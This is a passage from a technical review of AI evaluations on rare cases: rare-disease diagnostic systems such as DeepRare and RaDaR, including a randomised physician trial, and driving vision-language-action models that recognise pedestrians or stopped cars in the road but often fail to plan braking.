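The choice of language model made little difference. Over five public datasets, GPT-4o averaged 26.1% alone and 54.7% inside DeepRare, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 27.0% and 56.9%. The database of solved cases mattered more. On LIRICAL, DeepRare scored 39.5% without the database and 51.6 to 56.0% with it (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*). Much of the gain therefore depends on someone having already described a similar patient, which is least likely for the rarest diseases.

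A web search can also turn up the answer to a published test case, a risk that Jiang, Peng and colleagues note for all systems that retrieve outside information. This risk is lower for the Xinhua records because they come from the hospital's own files.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues also looked separately at diseases with ten or fewer test cases. DeepRare exceeded a Recall@1 of 80% on 31.8% of these diseases, compared with 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. This 8-point gap is much smaller than the 30 points DeepRare added on the public datasets. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ, and a disease with few test cases is not necessarily rare in the population. Still, the comparison suggests that the average gain overstates the benefit for the rarest diseases.

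Most of DeepRare's remaining errors come from misweighing findings or confusing similar diseases, not from gaps in knowledge. Specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from the system's top five. In 41%, DeepRare had given findings the wrong weight, for example by stressing a common antibody result over a more informative enzyme level. In another 38.5%, it had picked a nearly identical-looking disease. Factual errors and misused sources accounted for 2.5% each. More retrieval would probably not fix many of these cases, but a genetic test can often distinguish between two lookalike diseases.

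### Adding exome data

An exome test reads the protein-coding part of a patient's genome. Zhao, Wu and colleagues gave both DeepRare and Exomiser exome data for patients at two Chinese hospitals.

| Hospital | Patients | DeepRare, findings only | DeepRare with exome | Exomiser with exome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | 168 | 39.9% | 69.1% | 55.9% |
| Hunan | 162 | 33.3% | 63.6% | 58.0% |

The exome data added about 30 points at each hospital, roughly as much as DeepRare's searching added to a language model alone. DeepRare's lead over Exomiser was 22 patients at Xinhua and 9 in Hunan. Exomiser is one of DeepRare's components, so the result supports adding a language model to the older tool rather than replacing it. Genetic testing had confirmed every patient's diagnosis in this comparison, so the gain would be smaller among patients whose exome shows nothing conclusive.

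On 163 Xinhua cases, DeepRare also ranked the right disease first more often (64.4%) than five physicians with at least ten years of experience in rare diseases (54.6% on average). The physicians could search the internet but saw only the coded findings, not the notes or the patient. The results on full notes below suggest that this puts doctors at a disadvantage.

### A smaller gain on the hardest patients

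Nguyen, Gray and colleagues built liteOdyssey, a system that needs no database of solved cases. It gives an ordinary language model biomedical tools and a written eight-phase diagnostic procedure, which clinicians refined on 50 practice cases. On 1,243 benchmark cases, GPT-5.4 scored 26.5% alone and 59.3% with the procedure and tools. The gain was as large for the 679 diseases that never came up during development.

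The gain was largest for diseases that the researchers could not link to Orphanet. They took the missing link as a sign that a disease was newly described or poorly indexed. Recall@1 for these diseases rose from 10.7% to 60.7%. This is encouraging for the rarest categories, although the tools search public databases that may draw on the same papers as the test cases.

The system helped far less with patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people who remain undiagnosed after standard investigations. With a version of the procedure adapted to these patients, GPT-5.3 ranked the right disease first for 20.4% of 515 patients, compared with 16.7% unaided. These patients often have atypical symptoms in several organs, so retrieving the textbook description of a disease may not help much.

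### RaDaR and its synthetic patients

RaDaR, which *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* introduces, relies on special training instead of searching. It has 32 billion parameters, few enough for a hospital to run it on its own computers. Its developers trained it on 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 synthetic cases. They made up to 30 synthetic cases per disease as follows:

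1. Take the disease's profile from Orphanet and pick up to three of its frequent findings as the core of the case.
2. Add other findings at random, with common ones more likely to appear.
3. Replace a few findings with broader terms, mix in some from similar diseases, and drop others, so that the list is as imperfect as a real record.
4. Have GPT-4o write a case description from the list without knowing the disease, which keeps it from producing the same textbook patient every time.
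5. Tell GPT-4o the disease and have it correct any mistakes.

DeepSeek-R1 then generated the reasoning from each case to its diagnosis, and RaDaR was trained to reproduce it. The last round of training used pairs of RaDaR's own attempts to diagnose the same case, one right and one wrong.

To measure what the synthetic cases contributed, the developers trained a smaller model with 14 billion parameters on different mixtures of real and synthetic cases. The model included the right disease among its first five answers 37.6% of the time when trained only on real cases, and 39.1% when trained only on synthetic ones. Adding synthetic cases to real ones helped most on diseases that had no real training cases, where accuracy rose by 7.3 points. The gain was about the same for diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. The real cases covered 3.5% of those diseases, and adding the synthetic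 cases raised coverage to 32.8%.

The full RaDaR model shows a similar pattern. On case reports cut off before any decisive test, its Recall@5 was 42.5%, compared with 38.4% for the best competing open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. RaDaR's lead over the next best model was 1.1 points for diseases affecting 1 to 5 people in 10,000 and 6.9 points for the rarest group. The rarest diseases gained most because the developers could generate as many cases of an ultra-rare disease as of any other, whereas several remedies for image models helped common classes more than rare ones.

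More synthetic cases bring diminishing returns. Accuracy grew in proportion to n^0.082, where n is the number of synthetic cases per disease. Going from 1 case to 30 therefore multiplied accuracy by about 1.32, and each doubling multiplied it by about 1.06. On hospital records, the exponent was only 0.056.

Synthetic data can make up for a lack of patients only when a database already contains a usable profile of the disease. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases have no such profile, so RaDaR's training data contains no cases of them.

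### When fine-tuning leaves diseases out

MINT, the fine-tuned system that did much worse on diseases missing from its training data, can also be compared with retrieval. In *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with a model that diagnoses genetic syndromes from facial photographs and clinical details. They used it to list the ten most likely and ten least likely diseases for each training patient, then trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to prefer the first list to the second.

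The test used 5,980 clinical notes that a program generated from Phenopacket Store records. For comparison, the researchers also tested the same language model with disease descriptions retrieved from OMIM and the HPO database.

| Method | 72 diseases in the training data | 396 diseases not in it |
|---|---|---|
| MINT | 47.6% | 7.0% |
| Retrieval | 26.5% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning was much more accurate than retrieval on the diseases it covered, but retrieval was about twice as accurate on the others. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that 377 of the 396 unseen diseases never appeared in either of the lists used for training. The training had pushed the model towards the few hundred diseases on those lists, and they note that such training can make a model worse on other diseases than it was before. Retrieval's 13.8% may be somewhat inflated, since the descriptions and the patients can come from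 the same papers. But retrieval doesn't need a labelled case of each disease, and most diseases have none. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

### Full notes and lists of findings

Phenotype-matching tools, and systems like DeepRare that build on them, work from lists of coded findings. RaDaR can read the doctor's notes directly. To measure how much this matters, its developers tested it on the same patients using notes and using coded findings. They also ran DeepRare on these patients, with one of its tools and part of its case database unavailable. The table gives Recall@5.

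| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR, full notes | RaDaR, findings only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

RaDaR scored between 28 and 44 points lower when the notes were reduced to findings. With findings only, it did slightly better than DeepRare at one hospital and worse at the other two, so its large lead on full notes mainly reflects the information lost in coding and is weak evidence of which system reasons better.

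RareSeek-R1, another specially trained model, lost even more accuracy. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, tested it on 4,306 records from the institutions that had supplied its training data. Recall@1 was 68.4% with full notes and 19.2% with automatically extracted findings. Exomiser scored 5.7% on the extracted findings, far below its results on cases coded by experts. When the researchers kept only the findings that matched the profile of the correct disease, Exomiser's Recall@5 rose from 13.4% to 42.7% for patients with more than four such findings. That selection requires knowing the diagnosis, but the improvement shows how much the older tools depend on careful coding.

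Notes contain scans, family history, the course of the illness and the response to treatment, all of which a list of findings leaves out. Some of this information may reveal what the doctors suspected. A patient taking a drug for one particular disease has probably been diagnosed with it, at least tentatively. RaDaR's developers cut each record at the first explicit mention of the disease, but this would not remove every such clue. The advantage of full notes may therefore be smaller at a patient's first visit.

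### Fusing two ranked lists

Language models and phenotype-matching tools often get different patients right. Jiang, Peng and colleagues calculated that choosing perfectly between the two methods' top answers would be 10.3 points more accurate than using the better method alone. Their fusion model is designed to capture some of that gain by merging Phenomizer's top 100 diseases with a language model's top 10. Unlike the voting ensembles for food recalls, it weights the lists differently from patient to patient.

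The fusion model scores each disease d as

s(d) = w_T ÷ (κ + rank_T) + w_L ÷ (κ + rank_L),

where rank_T and rank_L are the disease's positions in the tool's list and the language model's list, w_T and w_L are the weights of the lists, and κ is a constant. A list that doesn't contain the disease contributes zero. With κ = 0, first place earns the whole weight, second place half and third place a third.

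Plain rank fusion, an older method, uses the same formula with equal weights for every patient and usually sets κ to 60. Suppose the tool ranks disease A first and B fourth, and the language model ranks C first and B third. The table shows the scores under plain fusion and under two possible pairs of weights, with κ = 0.

| Disease | Plain fusion | Tool 0.8, language model 0.2 | Tool 0.2, language model 0.8 |
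|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/61 = 0.016 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 1/64 + 1/63 = 0.031 | 0.8/4 + 0.2/3 = 0.27 | 0.2/4 + 0.8/3 = 0.32 |
| C | 1/61 = 0.016 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Plain fusion picks B, which neither system ranked first. With κ = 60 and lists of this length, any disease on both lists beats any disease on only one, because even tenth place on one list and hundredth on the other give 1/70 + 1/160 = 0.021. The weighted version picks A or C, depending on which list gets more weight, but being on both lists still helps a disease. If the language model's first choice is second on the tool's list, it beats the tool's first choice unless the tool's weight is above two thirds.

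A small neural network sets the weights for each patient. It looks at 39 features of each list, such as how clearly the leading disease stands out, whether the two lists agree, and how well the leading diseases fit the patient's findings according to their profiles. It then gives each list a reliability score a, and the tool's weight is

w_T = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a_T − a_L)).

Equal scores give weights of 0.5 each, and a lead of 1.39 for the tool gives 0.8 and 0.2.

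A hospital would want to replace its language model without retraining the network. Jiang, Peng and colleagues therefore tested each of eight open language models with a network trained without output from that model or any other in its family. They used profiles that excluded entries drawn only from the patient's own paper. For the second test set, RAMEDIS, they did train the network on output from the same language models, but for other patients.

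| Method, Recall@1 | Phenopacket Store | RAMEDIS |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomizer alone | 12.2% | 15.5% |
| Language models alone, average of eight | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Plain rank fusion | 10.9% | 35.6% |
| Learned weights | 20.0% | 35.7% |

Fusion with learned weights beat Phenomizer by 7.86 points on Phenopacket Store and by 20.18 points on RAMEDIS. On RAMEDIS, plain fusion did as well without training, so the gain there comes from combining two lists rather than from the weights. On Phenopacket Store, plain fusion was slightly worse than Phenomizer alone at ranking the right disease first, but it put the right disease in the top ten more often (33.3% against 24.3%). This pattern is expected, because plain fusion favours diseases on both lists over each system's first choice.

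The network also worked with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model that was not used in its training. Recall@1 rose from 16.57% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone to 21.76% with the network. Fusion can reduce accuracy when one system is much better than the other. On RAMEDIS, MedGemma-27B alone was right in 46.0% of cases, compared with 41.8% after fusion with Phenomizer.

The network learned mostly about disease profiles. Without the features that compare candidates with their profiles, accuracy on Phenopacket Store fell from 20.0% to 17.8%. Diseases with sparse profiles may therefore gain less. When the fusion model chose a disease from outside Phenomizer's first 100, it was right 10.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% when it promoted one from Phenomizer's second to tenth places. In about 45% of the tests on Phenopacket Store, the right disease was on neither list, so merging the lists could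 not have found it.

### RaDaR's randomised trial

Accuracy on past cases doesn't show whether a system helps doctors, who may ignore good suggestions or accept bad ones. RaDaR's developers tested whether their system helps in a randomised trial in January 2026. They recruited 84 physicians from 28 hospitals through social media, and 76 completed the trial. The physicians' median experience was four years.

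The test used 50 real rare-disease cases from Peking Union, cut off before the diagnosis or any definitive test. Each physician diagnosed five cases from their own specialty (internal medicine, paediatrics or neurology), first unaided and then with help. On the second attempt, the control group could search the internet but not use language models, while the other group could use both the internet and RaDaR. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group they came from, and accepted closely related diagnoses as correct.

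| | Internet search | Internet search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct, unaided | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct, with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| High confidence, among wrong diagnoses | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR's advantage over internet search alone was 21.44 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7), or about one more correct diagnosis per physician in five cases, with no extra time.

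The last row of the table is more worrying because it implies that physicians with RaDaR gave a confident wrong diagnosis in about 60 of 180 cases (33%), and those without it in about 39 of 200 (20%). RaDaR reduced total errors but made confident errors more common, and a confident doctor has less reason to order another test. The published results do not separate the cases in which RaDaR's own suggestion was wrong, so it is unclear how often physicians adopted its mistakes.

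The analysis excluded physicians who dropped out. If the groups started with 42 members each, as planned, six left the RaDaR group and two left the control group. Their exclusion can't explain the result, because the RaDaR group would still have averaged 42% if all six had got every case wrong. A bigger limitation is that the control group could not use any language model, so the trial shows that RaDaR is better than a search engine but not that it is better than a general chatbot. Every case was also a rare disease, and participants had good reason to expect this because they had answered questions about rare-disease diagnosis when they enrolled.

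### The estimate of lead time

The same paper uses the records of 113 patients at two hospitals, not a trial, to estimate how much earlier RaDaR could have suggested a diagnosis. The developers ran RaDaR on the information available at each visit and compared when the correct disease appeared on its list of up to ten with when doctors first recorded suspecting it.

RaDaR listed the right disease at an earlier visit than the doctors did for 61.1% of patients, at the same visit for 25.7%, and not at all for 13.3%. The average lead was 1.87 months. One patient had had fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years. RaDaR named the right group of disorders at the first visit, while the doctors first considered it at the fourth. A tissue test later supported it.

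No doctor saw the lists, so these 1.87 months are not time saved. To save time, a doctor would have had to pick the right disease out of up to ten and order the right test. The method also could not produce a negative lead, because the comparison stopped at the visit when the doctors first suspected the disease. Only 13 patients had a lead of more than three months. Most of the delay came before the period studied. Patients had been ill for an average of 40 months before they reached these hospitals, and the doctors there took another 6 months to suspect the disease.

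Older software produced similar estimates. In *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?*, Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues (2019) found that Ada DX, a probabilistic program, listed the correct disease among its top five suggestions before the clinical diagnosis in 53.8% of 93 cases. The two systems were tested on different patients, so this doesn't show that they are equally good.

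### Patients without a rare disease

All the accuracy figures in this section come from patients who had a rare disease, so they do not measure how often a system would suggest a rare disease for a patient with a common illness. *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (2026) reports that even advanced models for rare-disease diagnosis cannot tell common diseases from rare ones.

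The design of these systems makes the problem worse. DeepRare searches again when it rejects all its candidate diagnoses, which is sensible if the patient certainly has a rare disease but risky otherwise. Zhao, Wu and colleagues intend it for patients who already have reason to suspect a rare disease, and describe their work on screening other patients as preliminary.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have an undiagnosed rare disease, and that a system flags 6 of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. It would raise 6 true alarms and 99 false ones. Each false alarm could lead to genetic tests, specialist appointments and months of worry. The developers of the systems described here have not reported a false-alarm rate for such patients, so we don't know whether the real rate is higher or lower than 10%.

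The question is becoming more pressing as developers move from diagnosis to screening. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that searches all of a hospital's health records for patients who may have a rare disease.

Prospective studies, which follow new patients from before their diagnosis, could measure both missed diseases and false alarms. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues found no such studies in the literature up to February 2026. RaDaR's trial had a preregistered plan but used past cases. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* includes a prospective part on how the models' answers affect physicians.

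## Driving models tested on objects in the road

A driving system has to act on what it recognises, often within a second or two, whereas a diagnostic system only has to name the right disease. In tests published in 2026 that measured recognition and action separately, research models often recognised a person in the road but still planned a path through that person.

### From camera images to a planned path

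A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and outputs movements. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a design for driving that works in three steps:

1. A vision encoder turns recent images from several cameras into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The car's own recent motion becomes tokens too.
2. A pretrained vision-language model reads the tokens and writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why.
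3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path that fits the images, the recent motion and the explanation.

The path has 64 points a tenth of a second apart, so it covers the next 6.4 seconds. The network outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each point rather than a position, which keeps the path physically possible for a car.

Driving models learn largely by imitating recorded trips, which contain few emergencies. Their developers expect broad pretraining to make up for this, because situations that are rare in driving data may appear in other images and text. NVIDIA reports that its model plans up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path, and has 25% fewer close encounters in simulation. Both figures are relative, so they don't show how often the model avoids a hazard. Developers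 of world-action models hope for a similar benefit, but start from a network pretrained to generate video.

### ReactBench-AD and its paired scenes

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language-action models and two world-action models on real driving scenes into which they had inserted an object. They used 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, a standard driving benchmark, and 1,045 from PAI-AV, a dataset released by NVIDIA. The cars were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h.

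The researchers made three edited versions of each scene, adding a crossing pedestrian to one, a standing pedestrian to another and a stationary car to the third. They placed the object where the driving car's front bumper was 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later in the recording, so driving on as recorded would cause a collision. They rendered the object into the camera views and earlier frames that the models use, and changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow.

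Each model then made one plan from the original images and one from the edited images. The researchers scored both plans against the scene with the object in it. The effect of seeing the object is

ΔP = P(plan from edited images) − P(plan from original images),

where P is the share of plans that cause no collision in the first four seconds for which the car would be at fault. On NAVSIM, a safe plan must also stay on the drivable road. Scoring the original plan matters because some plans avoid the object by luck, for example when the model had intended to slow down anyway.

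The best result came from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, with a standing pedestrian 2.0 seconds ahead in PAI-AV scenes. Seeing the pedestrian raised the share of safe plans from 2.30% for the original plans to 37.99% for the edited plans, a gain of 35.69 points, but 62.01% of the edited plans were still unsafe. The table gives ΔP in percentage points at 2.0 seconds for all six models.

| Model and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
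|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, PAI-AV | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2, PAI-AV | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Unfamiliar input partly explains the Alpamayo models' results on NAVSIM, where they had fewer cameras and longer gaps between frames than in training. The other four models were trained on NAVSIM data, so this explanation does not apply to them. In the most extreme case, inserting a crossing pedestrian moved AutoVLA's plan by an average of less than five centimetres in 34.9% of scenes.

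The laws of physics explain few of these failures. A car at speed v that would reach an object after τ seconds is vτ metres away from it, and stopping in that distance takes a constant deceleration of

v² ÷ (2vτ) = v ÷ (2τ).

At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), a car needs to brake at 2.8 m/s² to stop before an object 2.0 seconds ahead. A passenger car on a dry road can manage about 8 m/s². At 0.5 seconds the car would need 11.1 m/s², so some of those collisions were unavoidable. At 1.0 seconds every collision was avoidable, yet only 5.1% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans for a standing pedestrian in PAI-AV scenes were safe.

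A plan that doesn't avoid a collision may still reduce the speed of impact. With a standing pedestrian 1.5 seconds ahead in PAI-AV scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 cut its average speed at contact from 20.8 to 10.5 km/h, which would probably make injuries less severe. AutoVLA, ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM never cut theirs by as much as 2 km/h.

### Recognising the pedestrian without stopping

The models can't have failed mainly because the inserted objects looked too artificial to recognise. Theodoridis and colleagues ran an ordinary object detector on the edited front-camera images, and it found the object in 99.3% of them. They also tested three models on 308 real scenes with a real stationary vehicle ahead, changing only the speed at which the car appeared to be travelling. With the vehicle 1.5 seconds away, at most 1.0% of the plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² would have been enough.

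The Alpamayo models' written explanations are more direct evidence of recognition. For the vast majority of inserted pedestrians, the explanation changed to mention the pedestrian and include an instruction to slow down or stop, but the planned path usually didn't slow the car enough. The two models described the standing pedestrian as in the lane about equally often (60% for Alpamayo 1.5 and 56% for Alpamayo 2), but the newer Alpamayo 2 braked much less and its safety improved less than half as much.

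Stationary cars caused a different problem. The models recognised the car but often failed to recognise the danger, which was that it was stationary. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5's explanation most often changed to an instruction to keep its distance, which is sensible behind a moving car.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, looked inside Alpamayo 1.5 to find where the connection between recognition and braking breaks down. They used simulated scenes in identical pairs, with and without an obstacle in the lane, and tested three possibilities:

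- **The model might not register the obstacle.** A simple classifier trained on the model's internal visual features told the paired scenes apart almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.998. Yet the model planned paths into the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 metres away.
- **The action expert might be unable to produce a hard stop.** The researchers gave it the obstacle's exact position and nudged each path, as it formed, towards stopping in time. They changed none of the model's weights. The share of paths that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all the remaining failures were at 8 metres, where some obstacles left no room to stop.
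- **What the model sees might have too little influence on its speed.** On 120 recordings of unusual situations, deleting the car's recent motion from the input changed how far ahead the car planned to go about 12 times as much as blanking out the cameras.

The third explanation fits best. In ordinary traffic, a car's speed over the next few seconds is usually close to its current speed, so a model that imitates recorded trips can do well by keeping the current speed. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of frames in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, in which a car was still heading at speed towards a stationary obstacle, because human drivers have usually slowed down by then. Driving data contains many pedestrians but very little of the emergency braking needed in the test.

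The written explanation has little effect on speed either. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, the share of explanations calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that contradictory instructions, such as to brake hard or accelerate, had no measurable effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path.

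Theodoridis and colleagues did find an effect in the same model when they replaced its explanation with an order to stop immediately. The share of collision-free plans rose by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, although more than half of the plans still ended in a collision. The explanation therefore probably influences the plan, but only weakly. For steering, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found that the direction stated in a model's explanation did not reliably predict the side on which its path ended. An engineer who audited only the explanations would overestimate how safely such a car drives.

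These failures need different remedies. More pictures of pedestrians would do little for a model that already recognises them, while a model that mistakes a stopped car for a moving one may need better training on motion. Cercola and colleagues also tested a trigger that brakes automatically based on the model's own visual features. At new simulated sites, the trigger cut the share of paths that ran into the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%, but it failed in a second simulator with different-looking images. Even after retraining on those images, it was better at telling a vehicle from an empty road than a stopped vehicle from a moving one.

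### Teaching a model to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether a short round of fine-tuning could teach ReCogDrive to brake. Rewarding good attempts alone would have done little, because almost none of the model's attempts involved stopping. When it made 32 attempts at each of 300 edited scenes, only 1.3% of the scenes had a safe attempt that the usual reward would have reinforced.

The researchers therefore wrote the correct answers themselves. They kept the recorded path but changed the speed along it, so that the car would brake at a constant rate and stop one metre short of the object. If v₀ is the car's speed and d the distance to the stopping point, the deceleration is

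a = v₀² ÷ (2d), up to a maximum of 8 m/s².

At 30 km/h with 10 metres to spare, this gives a deceleration of about 3.5 m/s². A model trained only on edited scenes with an object in the car's path might learn to brake for any inserted object, so the training data contained equal numbers of these scenes, edited scenes with an object beside the path, and ordinary scenes. Training took 276 steps and changed only the part of the model that produces the path.

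| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ΔP, inserted pedestrians and cars | +0.5 points | +41.4 points |
| ΔP, inserted animals (not in the training data) | +0.1 points | +28.1 points |
| Safe plans, real stationary vehicles | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Overall score on normal driving | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The results on animals and real vehicles show that the model learned to do more than react to signs of editing. They also suggest that its vision-language part, which training did not change, already encoded whether the road was blocked. Synthetic examples seem more clearly useful here than in the food recall competition, where simple repetition may explain much of the gain.

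In normal driving, the score fell slightly because the car made less progress, but collisions became a little rarer. In scenes without an inserted object, the new plans covered at least 20% less distance than the old ones in 0.9% of cases, and never braked harder than 4.5 m/s². But emergencies make up far less than 0.9% of driving, so if this rate held on the road, most of these slowdowns would be unnecessary.

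Better average driving does not automatically bring better emergency braking. ReCogDrive's published score on normal driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8 over its three original training stages. Over the same stages, its ΔP at speeds below 20 km/h for stationary cars 2.0 seconds ahead fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The first drop may partly reflect a change in how the model outputs its path, but that change does not explain the second drop.

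### Naming hazards that have no label

All the objects in ReactBench-AD's main test belong to familiar categories. The COOOL benchmark ("Challenge of Out-of-Label") instead covers hazards outside the fixed categories of standard driving datasets. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives kangaroos, wild boars, windblown plastic bags and smoke as examples. These are rare in labelled driving data, but not necessarily in pretraining data, since the web has many images of kangaroos, for example. Identifying the object matters because a car can safely drive over a plastic bag but not a boar.

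COOOL has just over 200 dashcam videos, with boxes already drawn around the objects in each frame. For every video, a system must detect when the driver reacts, pick out which objects are hazards, and name them. The organisers released no correct answers for training. Picek, Čermák and Hanzl (2024), in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*, describe the entry that came second of 32 teams:

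- To detect the driver's reaction, they looked for sudden changes in the motion of the whole picture and in the size of the boxes.
- To pick out hazards, they started with every object and removed those that an image classifier recognised as ordinary traffic, along with objects that barely moved.
- To name a hazard, they showed the vision-language model Molmo the five largest pictures of it, asked for likely labels, and kept the five most frequent words.

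| Task | Organisers' baseline | Picek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's reaction | 0.584 | 0.821 |
| Picking out hazards | 0.221 | 0.570 |
| Naming hazards | 0.009 | 0.162 |
| Average | 0.271 | 0.518 |

The reaction score is less impressive than it looks, because one can score 0.688 by assuming that the driver reacts in the first frame of every video. The winning team averaged 0.573.

Picking out unfamiliar hazards was much easier than naming them, because the classifier only had to recognise that an object wasn't ordinary traffic. It could label a boar a seal and still flag it correctly. The weakness of this approach is that it treats a stopped lorry as safe.

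The naming score probably understates how well the models recognized the objects, because the competition compared words with a hidden list. *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues, 2025) instead scored answers from 0 to 1 by how close they were in meaning to a human-written description of the hazard in each video. Its system averaged 0.39, far below the paper's 0.80 threshold for success. The system gave no answer for some videos, often because the hazard was small.

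The design of that system contributes to the misses. One model describes individual frames, another lists the objects in the whole video, and a language model keeps only the hazards that appear in both outputs. If each output independently included 60% of the hazards, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% would remain. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, but it is risky when a miss could be fatal.

Small vision-language models also struggle to recognise the most serious hazards. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh. The models judged whether a hazard was present with 88.0 to 89.2% accuracy, but always answering "yes" would have scored 89.0%. Their macro F1 over 12 hazard categories was about 10%. InternVL3-8B was the most accurate at judging severity, at 61.2%, yet it identified none of the 58 high-severity cases. By the rule of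 three, its true recall on such cases is probably no higher than about 5%. The severity labels are partly subjective, since one person labelled each image before reviewers checked it, but that can hardly explain why the model missed all 58.

A second competition, 2COOOL, has about 700 videos. Systems must write a short report of each hazard or accident and estimate how soon it will happen, who is involved and how severe any crash is.

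### Rare cases and hard cases

Developers who want more examples of difficult situations might look for rare ones. In *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how well that would work, using videos filmed by people walking through cities rather than from cars. Their model plans a walking route for the next five seconds.

They defined rarity from the data alone. Each ten-second clip's features combine the objects in view, their positions and the walker's movement. Features that appear in fewer clips get more weight, as rare words do in TF-IDF. A clip's score is the sum of its features' weights divided by the square root of the number of features, and the top 5% of clips count as rare. They defined difficulty from the model's mistakes. A clip is hard if it is among the worst 3% by either the average error along the route or the error at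 the route's end, which makes 4.92% of clips hard.

Only 24.18% of the hard clips were rare, and only 14.48% of the rare clips were hard. These figures can't both be right if, as stated, 4.92% of all clips were hard and 5% were rare. The first implies that 1.19% of all clips were both rare and hard (0.2418 × 4.92%), while the second implies 0.72% (0.1448 × 5%). Either way, the overlap is three to five times what chance would produce, so rarity predicts difficulty. But a search for rare scenes would have missed at least three quarters of the hard clips, because they were not rare.

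The size of the overlap also depends on the definition of rarity. If all features have equal weight, a clip with four times as many features gets twice the score, so crowded scenes tend to count as rare even when every element is fairly common.

Xia and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on extra clips and measured its average error on a separate test set.

| Extra training clips | Error, all clips | Error, hard clips |
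|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 cm | 28.6 cm |
| Random | 9.1 cm | 27.7 cm |
| Hard | 12.1 cm | 23.0 cm |
| Hard and random | 9.3 cm | 21.7 cm |

Training on hard clips alone made the model worse overall. Mixing in random clips prevented almost all of that decline and also gave the best result on hard clips, which supports the decision to include ordinary scenes when training ReCogDrive to brake.

### Limits as evidence about deployed cars

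ReactBench-AD measures how models handle an emergency, not how often they would get into one, so the 62.01% figure is not a crash rate. The benchmark places an object at close range in front of a car that is still moving at its recorded speed. On a real road, a driver or driving system would often have seen a standing pedestrian much earlier and slowed down.

The test is also open-loop, meaning that the model makes a single plan and no car follows it. A real car replans continually and might brake harder a moment later. Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 in a closed loop, where a simulated car follows the model's plans and the model receives the result. In 24 reconstructed scenes, adding a stationary car raised the rate of frontal collisions from about one in four to four in five. In another test, a car already in the scene stopped ahead, and the model hit it in 13 of the 24 cases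 that required braking. Replanning therefore does not solve the problem in simulation, although the collision rate of about one in four without the added car suggests that the simulation was already difficult for the model.

The tests used publicly available models that drive using cameras and a record of the car's motion. A company's cars may also have radar, lidar and a separate emergency brake, and their models may have been trained on far more examples of hazardous situations. The tests show that a model can recognise a hazard and fail to act on it, but road tests and incident records are needed to establish whether cars in service fail in this way, for example at stopped school buses.

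## Robotaxis and stopped school buses

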